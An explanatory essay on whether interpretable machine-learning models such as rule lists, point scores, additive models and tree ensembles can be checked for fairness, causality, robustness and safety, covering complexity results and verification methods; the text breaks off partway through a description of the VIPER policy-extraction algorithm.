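# Whether interpretable models can be checked for safety, fairness, causality and robustness

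## What is an interpretable model, and what should it make checkable?

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes in facts about a case, such as a defendant's age and record or the pixels of an X-ray, and returns a prediction. Developers usually judge a model by counting its mistakes on cases that they held back from the fitting, but a model that does well on this test may still treat women worse than men, or fail once a hospital buys a different scanner. An interpretable model is one whose own structure lets a person follow how the inputs become the prediction, and its defenders argue that people can therefore check it for such faults. The opposite is a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses this term both for functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for functions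 that a company keeps secret.

### Models that a person can read

The simplest kind of interpretable model is the point score, which a user calculates by adding a few whole numbers. Physicians have written hundreds of them. *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models* (2019) describes a score for difficult intubations that runs from 0 to 12, where a total of 4 or more is a warning. Algorithms can now find the points as well. RiskSLIM, for instance, searches for the small integers that best fit the data, while penalizing every feature it uses. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, list a screening tool for adult ADHD and a seizure score for intensive care among its uses. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) reports a RiskSLIM score for reoffending, based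 on Kentucky data, that consists only of one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five. Somebody with four prior arrests therefore scores 2.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction. A rule list is a tree with a single trunk. Rudin prints one that an algorithm called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida:

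1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On those data, the list has similar error rates to COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool that US courts use widely and that takes in more than 130 factors. A few minutes with the list can also show a reader patterns that error rates would not. For a woman with two prior offences, the list predicts no arrest at age 20, an arrest from 21 to 23, and no arrest at 24. It is hard to think of a good reason for this, and a court planning to adopt the list could demand one.

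An additive model gives each input feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$g(y) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $y$ is the expected outcome, $f_0$ a baseline, $x_j$ the value of feature $j$ and $f_j$ the curve for that feature. The link function $g$ fits the sum to the type of outcome; for a yes-or-no outcome, it usually turns a probability into log-odds. In an invented example, the baseline is −2, the age curve is +0.8 for a 70-year-old patient, and the blood-pressure curve is −0.3 for her reading. The sum is −1.5, which corresponds to a risk of about 18 per cent. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) points out that anyone can plot $f_j$ because it depends on only one feature. The plot for age therefore applies to every patient, whatever their other values.

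The explainable boosting machine, a popular additive model, builds its curves from many small decision trees. Each finished curve works as a lookup table, as *InterpretML* (2019) puts it, so a reader can ignore the trees behind it. Many versions add terms for pairs of features, and a heat map can show each pair, as Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) note in *Interpretability and Explainability*. When a pair includes age, the age curve alone no longer shows how age affects the model's prediction in full.

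A single pixel means nothing to a reader, so interpretable models for images need a different design. One option is a concept bottleneck model, which is a neural network with two stages. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. A first network $g$ maps the image $x$ to ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and a second network $f$ maps the concepts to a severity grade. The prediction is $f(g(x))$, so the image can influence the grade only through the ten values. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite that value and see how the grade changes.

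A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a bird classifier with ten prototypes for each of 200 species. Each prototype is a patch from a training photograph of that species. For each prototype, the network finds the closest patch in the new photograph and turns the distance into a similarity score. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a head prototype and the wing scored 4.392 against a wing prototype. The network weights these scores, adds them up for each species and picks the species with the highest total.

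In both designs an ordinary deep network still turns pixels into concepts or patch features, so a reader can follow only the last steps, and later experiments have found cases where even those are misleading. The approach has nevertheless been extended to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and a concept layer that draws on a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Its developers report that its average benchmark performance is within roughly 10 per cent of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Part of each prediction still bypasses the named concepts, though the developers report that this part shrinks as the models grow.

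### Explaining a black box afterwards

The alternative is post-hoc explanation, which leaves the black box unchanged and uses a second method to explain it. LIME and SHAP, two well-known methods, estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction.

Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box on every input would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and the user does not know when. An explanation can also match the black box's predictions while using different variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data,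 so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that does not.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that a tiny change to the input can produce a quite different explanation while the prediction stays the same, because the explanation approximates a complex function with a simpler one. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that methods that treat the model as a black box can never certify procedural fairness, or fairness in how a model reaches its decisions.

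These arguments count against approximate explanations of a black box, but not against direct tests of it. Anyone who can run COMPAS twice on the same person, with one answer changed, learns whether that answer mattered for that person. The arguments also do not show that reading an interpretable model settles a question about fairness. But someone reading a rule list can be certain that they are looking at the function itself.

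### The claim

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) is the best-known statement of what interpretability is for. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for interpretability arises from incompleteness, because the people who set the problem could not write down everything they wanted. Some systems don't need to explain themselves. Machines that sort letters by postal code don't because their mistakes do little harm, and aircraft collision-avoidance systems don't because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the systems in use.

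They distinguish an incomplete problem statement from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. They can't do that for a requirement nobody has stated. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so its makers can't test them all. A lender may want a "fair" loan model without being able to say exactly what that means. A clinical system may be designed to lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. In such cases an explanation can reveal what is missing, so interpretability can help with "qualitatively ascertaining" whether a system is fair, reliable, robust or causally sound.

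The Florida rule list supports Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument. Presumably nobody gave CORELS a requirement that a woman's predicted risk should not jump at 21 and drop back at 24, because nobody had thought of it, but a reader sees the fault immediately. People who use this argument often overlook that once somebody has stated a requirement exactly, a tester can measure it on any model whose outputs are available, whether or not the model is readable. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge this, noting that researchers on fairness and privacy formalised some of their criteria and that rigorous work followed without any need for interpretability. Reading a model therefore seems most useful before anyone has stated the requirement.

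Rudin recommends that organisations use interpretable models and stop explaining black boxes when a decision can ruin someone's life, as in bail, parole or medicine. An interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which is faithful to the computation. Errors are also easier to find. A judge using a transparent score could see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves this out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know. Short models also leave less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries will contain an error more often than not. Rudin also raises the possibility of a rule against deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well.

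Researchers disagree about how far interpretability reduces accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that the two necessarily conflict, at least where the data come as a table of meaningful features. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, are more cautious and expect simple models to lose accuracy on complex data. Results for the neural networks described above are mixed. Koh and colleagues' best bottleneck models had a slightly lower error than a standard network on knee X-rays (0.418 against 0.441), but a higher one on birds (19.9 per cent of photographs misclassified against 17.5). In Chen and colleagues' tests, adding prototypes lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the underlying network, and raised it for two of the six networks.

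These claims vary in strength. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that interpretability can "assist", and Rudin writes that bias "can be much easier to detect and debate" in an interpretable model. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) goes much further, describing interpretation as "ensuring" that models are fair, ethical, safe and trustworthy. The weaker claim, that interpretability helps people notice faults, is plausible, but ensuring that a model has no faults would take a proof or something close to one.

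### Lipton's objection

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) complains that people who call models interpretable rarely say what they mean, and it distinguishes several meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning on its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the fitting procedure, for instance whether it provably converges to one solution. Post-hoc explanation, by contrast, may convey useful information without showing how the model works.

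A model can have one of these properties without another. A tree with thousands of branches is decomposable but too large for anyone to hold in mind. A linear model on heavily engineered features may be short but have inputs that mean nothing to a reader. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a sprawling rule list. He also warns that the obvious reading of a weight can be wrong. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Each weight is correct within its own model, but at least one would mislead someone who took it as the effect of vaccines.

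Rudin accepts that no all-purpose definition exists and sees little harm in that, because accuracy also has many measures and people choose the one that suits the task. Ten years after Lipton's paper, the definitions are still changing. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability and explainability as separate scales on which to place a model. The claim that interpretable models are checkable survives the lack of a single definition, but it has to be split into separate claims for different kinds of check. For example, a judge who wants to retrace one defendant's score needs a simulatable model, while a doctor who wants to inspect the age curve needs only a decomposable one, which can be an additive model with a hundred features.

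### Four properties, and where each one lives

A model behaves safely if none of its outputs would lead to unacceptable harm in any situation it may encounter. To check this exactly, somebody must first write a specification of which outputs the model must or must not give for which inputs.

A model is fair if it does not disadvantage people because of a protected attribute such as sex or race. Many proposed measures of fairness compare the model's predictions or errors between groups.

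Doshi-Velez and Kim use "causality" to mean that if changing an input changes a model's prediction, making the same change in the real system would change the outcome as predicted.

Robustness means that predictions stay correct, or at least stay the same, when the inputs contain small errors or when the population changes.

How much a reader can learn about any of these depends on the question. Some questions concern only the function, so a reader can answer them from the Florida list's four lines, and no data could overturn the answers. For example, the list can treat a man and a woman with the same record differently, because its first rule flags a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not a 19-year-old woman with one. One mistyped digit in the man's age can also flip his prediction, because the first rule stops applying to him at 21.

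The answers to other questions depend on the population as well as the function. Suppose a court asks whether the list has a higher false positive rate for men than for women, meaning that among people who will not be arrested, it flags a larger share of the men than of the women. The answer depends on how many of the men are between 18 and 20, how long the criminal records of both sexes are, and who goes on to be arrested. A county with older defendants could get a different answer from the same list. The court therefore needs the rules and data on the population it is asking about. Murdoch and colleagues warn that any mismatch between the collected data and the population of interest will carry over into the model.

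A third group of questions is about the world the data came from. The Florida records contain arrests, and an arrest depends on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. We can't tell how much of the pattern comes from each by reading the rules or by collecting more of the same records. Causal questions also belong to this group. Koh and colleagues note that their edits change a concept within the model, not the patient. They imagine a model that grades arthritis partly by swelling. Overwriting the swelling value would change the predicted grade, even if swelling in a real knee has no effect on whether the patient has arthritis.

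A model can pass at the first two levels and still be dangerous at the third. Lipton recounts a case in which a model that predicted death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. A reader could see this in the model's function, and the hospital data supported it, since patients with asthma did die less often. But they survived more often because doctors treated them more aggressively, and a hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withheld that treatment from them.

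## How much computation does it take to question an interpretable model?

The Florida list is short enough to check by eye. A tree with a thousand leaves is just as open to inspection, but nobody could tell by reading it whether a defendant's sex ever decides the outcome, so a program has to search the tree for the answer. Many checks work this way, with a program using the model's structure to answer an exact question about it. Complexity theorists, who study how the running time of programs grows with the size of a problem, have worked out which of these questions a program can always answer quickly.

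### Four questions about a loan

An invented bank gives loan applicants 4 points for a steady job, 4 for a clean payment record, 2 for savings and 1 for living in a particular postcode area. It approves anyone with at least 6 points. One applicant has a steady job and a clean record but no savings, and she lives in the area. She scores 9 and gets the loan.

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix the decision, whatever the values of the other features. Her job and payment record are a sufficient reason because together they bring 8 points, though neither is enough alone. This set leaves out her postcode, so her postcode made no difference to the decision.

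The minimum change is the smallest number of features that must change to flip the decision. For her it is one, because without the job she would have 5 points.

Counting completions means fixing some features and counting how many combinations of the rest lead to approval. If the bank knows only that somebody has a steady job, six of the eight combinations of the other three features lead to approval.

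A feature is redundant if changing it never changes the decision. This is the formal version of the claim that "the model never uses this attribute". In the example, the postcode is redundant even though it earns a point. The other features can only add up to even totals, so the extra point turns a 4 into a 5 or a 6 into a 7 and never moves anyone across the cut-off. It would still be reasonable to object to the postcode point, because it would affect decisions if the bank moved its cut-off to 5 or 7. Redundancy also doesn't rule out proxies, since a model's decisions can depend on other features that carry the same information as the redundant one.

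### What makes a question hard

A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every possible input does not meet this standard. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, and sixty have about a billion billion.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a program can quickly confirm a "yes" if given the right evidence. "Can two changes flip this decision?" is in NP because anyone shown the two changes can make them and run the model again. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. For coNP-complete problems, a program can quickly confirm a "no" if given the right evidence. "Is postcode redundant?" has this form, because two applicants who differ only in postcode and get different decisions would show that the answer is "no", but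 there may be no short proof that no such pair exists. #P-hard problems (pronounced "sharp P") are at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any of these hard problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

### Trees, linear models and neural networks

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used these classes to test the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. All their models have yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Their decision diagrams include trees and also let branches rejoin, as long as no path tests the same feature twice. Their linear models are weighted sums with a cut-off, like the loan score.

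| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few changes flip the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* features? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (believed harder than NP) |
| How many completions get a "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

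The quick methods exploit the structure of the model. To find the minimum change in a tree, a program works upwards from the leaves, noting at each branching point the fewest features that would have to change to reach a leaf with the other answer. The number at the root is the minimum change. For a linear model, the program ranks the features by how much each supports the current decision, then flips them in that order until the decision changes. No such shortcut is known for neural networks in general, so the results support the common belief that they are less interpretable. The results don't rank trees against linear models, because counting is easier for trees and finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear models.

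Barceló and colleagues do not claim that interpretability should be defined by how much computation it takes to question a model. Such a definition would differ from Lipton's simulatability, since a computer can quickly find the minimum change even in a tree that no person could work through.

The one hard entry for trees, finding the smallest sufficient reason, matters less than it seems to, because a program can find in polynomial time a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped. It starts with the features on the applicant's path through the tree, which are always a sufficient reason, and drops them one at a time as long as the rest still suffice. The result may be larger than the smallest sufficient reason, because dropping features in a different order might have led to a shorter one.

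Even the smallest sufficient reason can be useless to a reader. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with a thousand yes-or-no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the cut-off is 1,250. If every feature is a "yes", the smallest sufficient reason contains 251 features: the first and any 250 others. But if only the first feature is fixed and the rest are set by tossing coins, the decision stays the same with a probability above 0.999999. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a program can quickly find a smallest set of features that keeps the decision the same with roughly a chosen probability. Earlier work had shown that the same task is hard for trees, even approximately.

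An auditor will often care more about the whole model than about one applicant. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that a program can find, in polynomial time, the smallest set of features that determines every prediction of a tree, although the same task for a single prediction is NP-complete. The task is easier for the whole model because the set consists of exactly the features that are not redundant, so a program can test them one by one. In a tree, sex matters if two leaves with different predictions have paths that conflict only on sex. A tree with a thousand leaves has about half a million pairs of leaves, which a laptop can compare in seconds.

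### Rule lists are harder than they look

Some questions take more computation to answer about a rule list than about a tree, even though the list seems easier to follow. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) covers trees, rule lists, unordered sets of rules, and ensembles of models that vote. For trees, a program can always find in polynomial time a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped. For rule lists and rule sets, finding one is coNP-hard, even if every rule has only a few conditions.

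Rule lists are harder to question than trees because earlier rules block later ones. A program can find out whether a tree ever predicts an arrest by looking through its leaves. The last rule of a list, however, applies only to people who fail at least one condition of every earlier rule. Finding such a person when there are hundreds of earlier rules is the satisfiability problem, the textbook example of an NP-complete problem. A rule list is still a tree with a single trunk, but each of its questions can combine several features, whereas the results for trees assume that each question tests one. Rewriting a list so that each question tests one feature can enormously increase the number of branches.

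Ordyniak and colleagues also asked which part of a model makes it hard to question. They used parameterized complexity, which assumes some quantity is small and examines whether the running time grows steeply only with that quantity. For rule lists, the number of rules is such a quantity, so a list with few rules stays manageable even if it uses many features. For a single tree, a program can look for small sufficient reasons by trying every set of features of that size, and 30 features give only 4,060 sets of three. But a large enough collection of trees is hard to question even if every tree in it is tiny, which is one reason to count a random forest as a black box although each of its trees is readable.

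### Additive models

Additive models have a separate curve for each feature. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that whether this makes the models as easy to question as expected depends on what the inputs look like and how the curves are built.

The invented patient from the previous section shows how the easy cases work. Her baseline was −2, her age added 0.8 and her blood pressure added −0.3, for a total of −1.5. Suppose the hospital raises an alarm when the total reaches zero. To check whether her age is enough to rule out an alarm, a program keeps her age's contribution at 0.8 and changes her blood pressure to the value at which its curve is highest. If that peak is 0.9, the total becomes −0.3 and her age is a sufficient reason. If the peak is 1.3, the total becomes 0.1 and it isn't. With more features, the program ranks them by how far each curve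 could move the total towards an alarm. It then holds them at their actual values, starting with the largest possible move, until the rest can no longer cause an alarm. The same ranking also gives the minimum change.

The amount of computation therefore depends on how hard it is to find the highest and lowest points of each curve. If a feature has only a few fixed values, the program tries them all. If the curve is a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, the program calculates the turning points of each piece. Both methods take polynomial time. Bassan and colleagues report that the same questions become hard on continuous inputs if the curves come from neural networks, as in a neural additive model, or from boosted trees, as in an explainable boosting machine. Checking a sufficient reason is then coNP-complete, and finding the minimum change is NP-complete.

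The result is convincing for neural networks, where a single curve can have a huge number of bends. For explainable boosting machines, it is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition, in which every tree behind a curve splits a single feature at thresholds. The sum of such trees is a step function with at most one more step than there are thresholds. A program can evaluate each step once, take the highest and lowest values, and then proceed as it would for a spline. Developers also usually sort continuous features into bins before fitting these models, which limits the number of values to try. So an explainable boosting machine with only single-feature curves looks easy to question in practice.

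Pair terms are a more serious problem, and Bassan and colleagues leave them to future work. If one heat map covers age and blood pressure and another covers age and weight, a program can't pick the worst point of each map separately, because both maps must use the same age. Finding the worst total for many overlapping pairs is NP-hard in general, even when every feature has only two values, yes or no.

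Checking whether a feature is redundant follows a different pattern from the other questions. It is coNP-complete in almost every setting that Bassan and colleagues examined, including features with a few fixed values, but takes polynomial time for spline models on continuous inputs. In the loan score, the postcode point was redundant only because no applicant could have exactly 5 points from the other features, and a program may have to examine a great many combinations to find such gaps. Smooth curves on continuous inputs leave no gaps. If the model gives both answers, the other features can bring the total as close to the cut-off as one likes. Any rise or dip in the remaining curve then changes someone's decision, so a feature is redundant only if its curve is flat.

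This makes the difficulty of checking for redundancy less troubling for an auditor. In any additive model without pair terms, if the curve for sex is flat, sex never directly affects the output. The hard cases are those where the curve is not flat but happens never to change a decision. Few regulators would accept that as a defence, since a small change to the cut-off could allow sex to change decisions.

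### Models of practical size

These hardness results all concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no program is fast on every model of a given kind as the models grow. The results imply little about any particular small model. For example, with ages from 18 to 100, both sexes and up to 40 prior offences, the Florida list has fewer than 7,000 possible inputs, so a program can try them all.

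Point scores remain practical to analyse even with many more features. A score with 50 yes-or-no features worth up to 10 points each has about a million billion possible inputs but at most 501 possible totals. A program can go through the features one at a time and record how many combinations lead to each total. Barceló and colleagues use this method to count completions quickly for linear models whose weights are small whole numbers, and the same record can be used to determine redundancy. Bassan and colleagues recommend rounding the weights of additive models for this reason. The answer then applies to the rounded model, so the organisation should use the rounded model.

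Sampling avoids the difficulty of exact counting when an estimate is enough. By a standard bound that Subercaseaux and colleagues use, about 26,500 random completions are enough to estimate the share of approvals to within one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence, whatever the size of the model. Sampling works equally well on a black box, so it is no argument for interpretability. It will also probably miss a fault that affects only one combination in a million. And because random combinations include 18-year-olds with 40 prior offences as often as any other combination, the estimate does not show what share of real applicants the bank would approve.

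The hardness matters in practice for neural additive models, and researchers have now measured the computation involved. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the smallest set of features that provably fixes a prediction while the others vary within a small range around their actual values. The method uses a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output stays above a given bound. The method first brackets the lowest point of each feature's curve, narrowing the brackets until they no longer overlap and the features can be ranked. It then finds the right number of features by repeated halving. With 30 features, this search takes about five checks of the whole model, whereas an ordinary neural network could require up to a billion.

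The method found much smaller sets than the standard approach, which drops features one at a time in a fixed order. On breast cancer data, the average set had 4 features instead of about 17, and the search took 36 seconds instead of more than 10 minutes. On home-equity credit applications, the sets were also smaller (5.6 features instead of 15.6), but the search took longer, 318 seconds instead of 146. At 318 seconds each, explaining 10,000 decisions one after another would take about 37 days. Verifiers also have time limits and numerical tolerances, and they don't yet scale to the largest networks.

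People normally read a neural additive model by plotting each curve from sampled points, which is far faster than proving how the curve behaves. The same experiments tested how reliable sampling is by replacing every proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The search then took 5 to 7 seconds, but the verifier confirmed only 31 per cent of the resulting sets on one credit dataset and 25 per cent on the other. On average the sampled sets were smaller than the smallest sets that could suffice, so many of them had to be wrong. A neural network's curve can dip between two sampled points, and the plot will not show it. An explainable boosting machine does not have this problem, because its lookup table lists every step of the curve.

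## Can robustness and safe behaviour be proved?

Under the Florida rule list, one mistyped digit in a young man's age can flip his prediction. A court worried about such errors would want to know how large one must be to change a decision. A program can calculate this exactly for a linear model or a single tree, and a person can do it by hand if the model is small. Safe behaviour is harder to prove because someone must first define what counts as safe. If the model controls a machine, the proof also needs a description of how the machine responds.

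### How far a case is from the other answer

A linear classifier multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and returns "yes" if the total is above zero. Suppose that each feature may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction. An error of that size in feature $i$ moves the total by $\varepsilon|w_i|$. In the worst case all the errors push the total towards zero, and together they move it by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. The decision can't flip while this is smaller than the total's distance from zero, so any error below the following radius is harmless:

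$$r = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

With weights of 2 and −1, no constant and an input of (1, 1), the total is 1. The sizes of the weights add up to 3, so the radius is 1/3. If the first feature drops by 1/3 and the second rises by 1/3, the total becomes 4/3 − 4/3 = 0, which is the cut-off.

The formula allows the same error in every feature, which makes little sense if one is age in years and another is income in euros. Researchers usually rescale all features to run from 0 to 1. An auditor could instead choose a separate allowance for each feature, say two years for age and 500 euros for income, multiply each allowance by the size of the feature's weight, and check whether the sum reaches the cut-off. For an additive model without pair terms, the auditor replaces each product with the most that the feature's curve can change the total within the allowance.

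In a decision tree, each split on the path to a leaf compares one feature with a threshold. The inputs that reach the leaf therefore fill a box, with a lower and an upper limit, possibly infinite, for each feature. An input's robustness radius is its distance to the nearest box with a different label.

For example, a tree might return "yes" if $x_1$ is above 3 and $x_2$ is above 5, and "no" otherwise. The input (4, 7) gets a "yes". One "no" box contains every input with $x_1$ at 3 or below, and (4, 7) reaches it if $x_1$ drops by 1. The other contains every input with $x_1$ above 3 and $x_2$ at 5 or below, and (4, 7) reaches it if $x_2$ drops by 2. The radius is the smaller of these distances, 1. When an input can reach a box only by changing several features, the distance is the largest of those changes, because the errors may all happen at once.

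Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, showed that a program can find this radius in time proportional to the number of nodes in the tree. The program goes through the tree once, narrowing one side of one feature's range at each split and recording the distance to each leaf with a different label. The smallest of these distances is the exact radius. The method can easily handle a tree with a thousand leaves.

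Any model with a cut-off has some cases close to it, so a small radius isn't always a fault. A model that gives everybody the same answer has a large radius even where that answer is wrong, so researchers often count a case as robust only if the prediction is also correct. The radius covers only errors in one person's data, not a change in the population.

### Many trees voting

Developers often combine many trees, which vote or add up their scores. The exact answer then becomes hard to compute. Chen and colleagues credit Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph with proving that the problem is NP-complete for such ensembles.

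Tree ensembles are hard to check because a change to the input that fools one tree may rule out the changes that fool another. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three trees that decide by majority vote. A feature has the value 11, and an attacker can change it by up to 2. The first tree gives the wrong answer if the value falls to 10 or below, and the second if it rises above 12. The third tree's threshold is 17, which the attacker can't reach. The attacker can fool either of the first two trees but not both at once, so the majority stays correct. A program that checked the trees one at a time would count two fooled trees out of three and wrongly report that the ensemble could be fooled.

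Chen and colleagues turned the search for compatible errors into a graph problem. Their program draws a dot for every leaf that the input could reach within the permitted error, and it joins two dots from different trees if their boxes overlap. In the example, the wrong-answer leaves of the first two trees stay unjoined. A set of dots that are all joined to one another is a clique, and the largest possible clique has one dot from each tree. If every two boxes in a set overlap, they all share a common region, which is not always true of other shapes, such as discs. Each maximum clique therefore corresponds to a possible input, and the decision can flip only if the leaf scores in some maximum clique add up to the other answer.

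For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, the running time is at most on the order of $n^K$ or $(2Kn)^d$, whichever is smaller. This is manageable with few trees or few features. Ensembles in practice often have hundreds of trees and many features, so Chen and colleagues compute a lower bound on the radius instead. Their program finds the cliques within small groups of trees, takes the most damaging one from each group, and adds these up as if they were all compatible. The resulting bound never overstates the model's robustness, and merging more groups tightens it.

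They tested the method on boosted ensembles, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. On data about particle collisions, an exact method based on integer programming took an average of 68 minutes per case. The new method took 1.3 seconds and guaranteed 79 per cent of the exact radius. Across nine datasets, the guaranteed share ranged from 66 to 100 per cent.

Verification measures a model's robustness without improving it. On images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, the average exact radius was 0.011 for an ordinary boosted ensemble, so a change too small for anyone to notice was typically enough to alter the answer. Training an ensemble to account for worst-case changes raised the average to 0.264.

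Model size is still an obstacle to verification. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and that the time grows exponentially with model size. Random forests took about ten times as long to verify as boosted ensembles.

### Training ensembles for easy proofs

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues avoid the hard problem by training only "large-spread" ensembles, in which any two thresholds for the same feature in different trees lie more than $2k$ apart, where $k$ is the largest permitted error. The thresholds at 10 and 12 in the example would break this rule, because an error of 2 can move a value of 11 across either of them. Under the rule, an error in one feature can affect at most one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore never conflict, so a program can check the trees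 separately and combine the results.

To build a large-spread forest, the researchers train an ordinary random forest, pick out trees that clash as little as possible, and shift the remaining clashing thresholds apart. On a handwriting task with 101 trees, SILVA, a verifier for ordinary forests, failed to reach an answer for 166 test images even with ten minutes for each. The verifier for large-spread forests reached an answer for every test image in a total of 129 seconds. The share of images that the forest classified correctly despite any permitted error rose from somewhere between 62 and 72 per cent to 94 per cent, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

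The trade-off was worse on malware detection. Accuracy with 101 trees fell from 98 per cent to 89 per cent at the smallest error size, while robustness rose only from 88 to 89 per cent. Few security teams would accept five times as many mistakes to gain one percentage point of proven robustness, though Calzavara and colleagues describe the general loss of accuracy as acceptable.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same rule to boosted ensembles, excluding thresholds from later trees if they are too close to one in an earlier tree. This version lost much less accuracy, matching ordinary boosted ensembles on all three datasets. If every feature may be off by up to $k$, the verifier finds the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree and adds up the damage. For ordinary ensembles this sum is only a bound, but the rule makes it exact.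 On spam data, the verifier needed 4 seconds for 500 cases, while SILVA needed 2,142 seconds for an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On handwritten digits, SILVA was just as fast.

The result depends on which changes to the input the specification permits. If it limits an attacker's total change across all features, the problem is NP-hard again, even for large-spread boosted ensembles. The attacker has to choose which trees to target within that limit, as in the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. Calzavara and colleagues found that their program for this case was still fast in practice, though accuracy fell by up to 3 percentage points.

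A person couldn't understand these ensembles by reading them, but a program can prove exact facts about a forest of 101 trees, each up to six questions deep, in less than a second. The spacing between thresholds helps the program but doesn't make the ensembles easier to read. So an organisation that only wants proofs of robustness may not need an interpretable model.

All these proofs also concern one input at a time. If a model is reported as 94 per cent robust, the verifier proved it robust on 94 per cent of the test cases, which doesn't guarantee that it will be robust on the next case. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues leave guarantees independent of a test set for future work.

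### Safety rules and controllers

Some safety rules cover every input. A hospital might demand that a triage tree never classify a patient with an oxygen saturation below 85 per cent as low risk. This rule applies to a box of inputs in which oxygen saturation is below 85 per cent and every other feature can take any value. A program only needs to check whether any "low risk" leaf overlaps the box, and a nurse could do the same by eye on a small tree. The clique method of Chen and colleagues also accepts boxes of any shape, so it can check such rules on ensembles.

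A controller is harder to verify because it acts repeatedly. It takes in the current state of a machine or a game and chooses an action, which affects the next state. Reinforcement learning trains controllers by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the trained controller, or policy, is usually a neural network. A slightly bad action may do no harm at first but cause a crash fifty steps later. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) argues that verification must therefore account for time and for the interaction between controller and environment, not only the robustness of single outputs.

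Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proposed replacing the network with a decision tree that imitates it. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Let a trained neural network play several games, and record each state together with the action that the network chose.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the action from the state.
3. Let the tree play. Its small mistakes lead to states that the network never reached, so record what the network would have done in those states.
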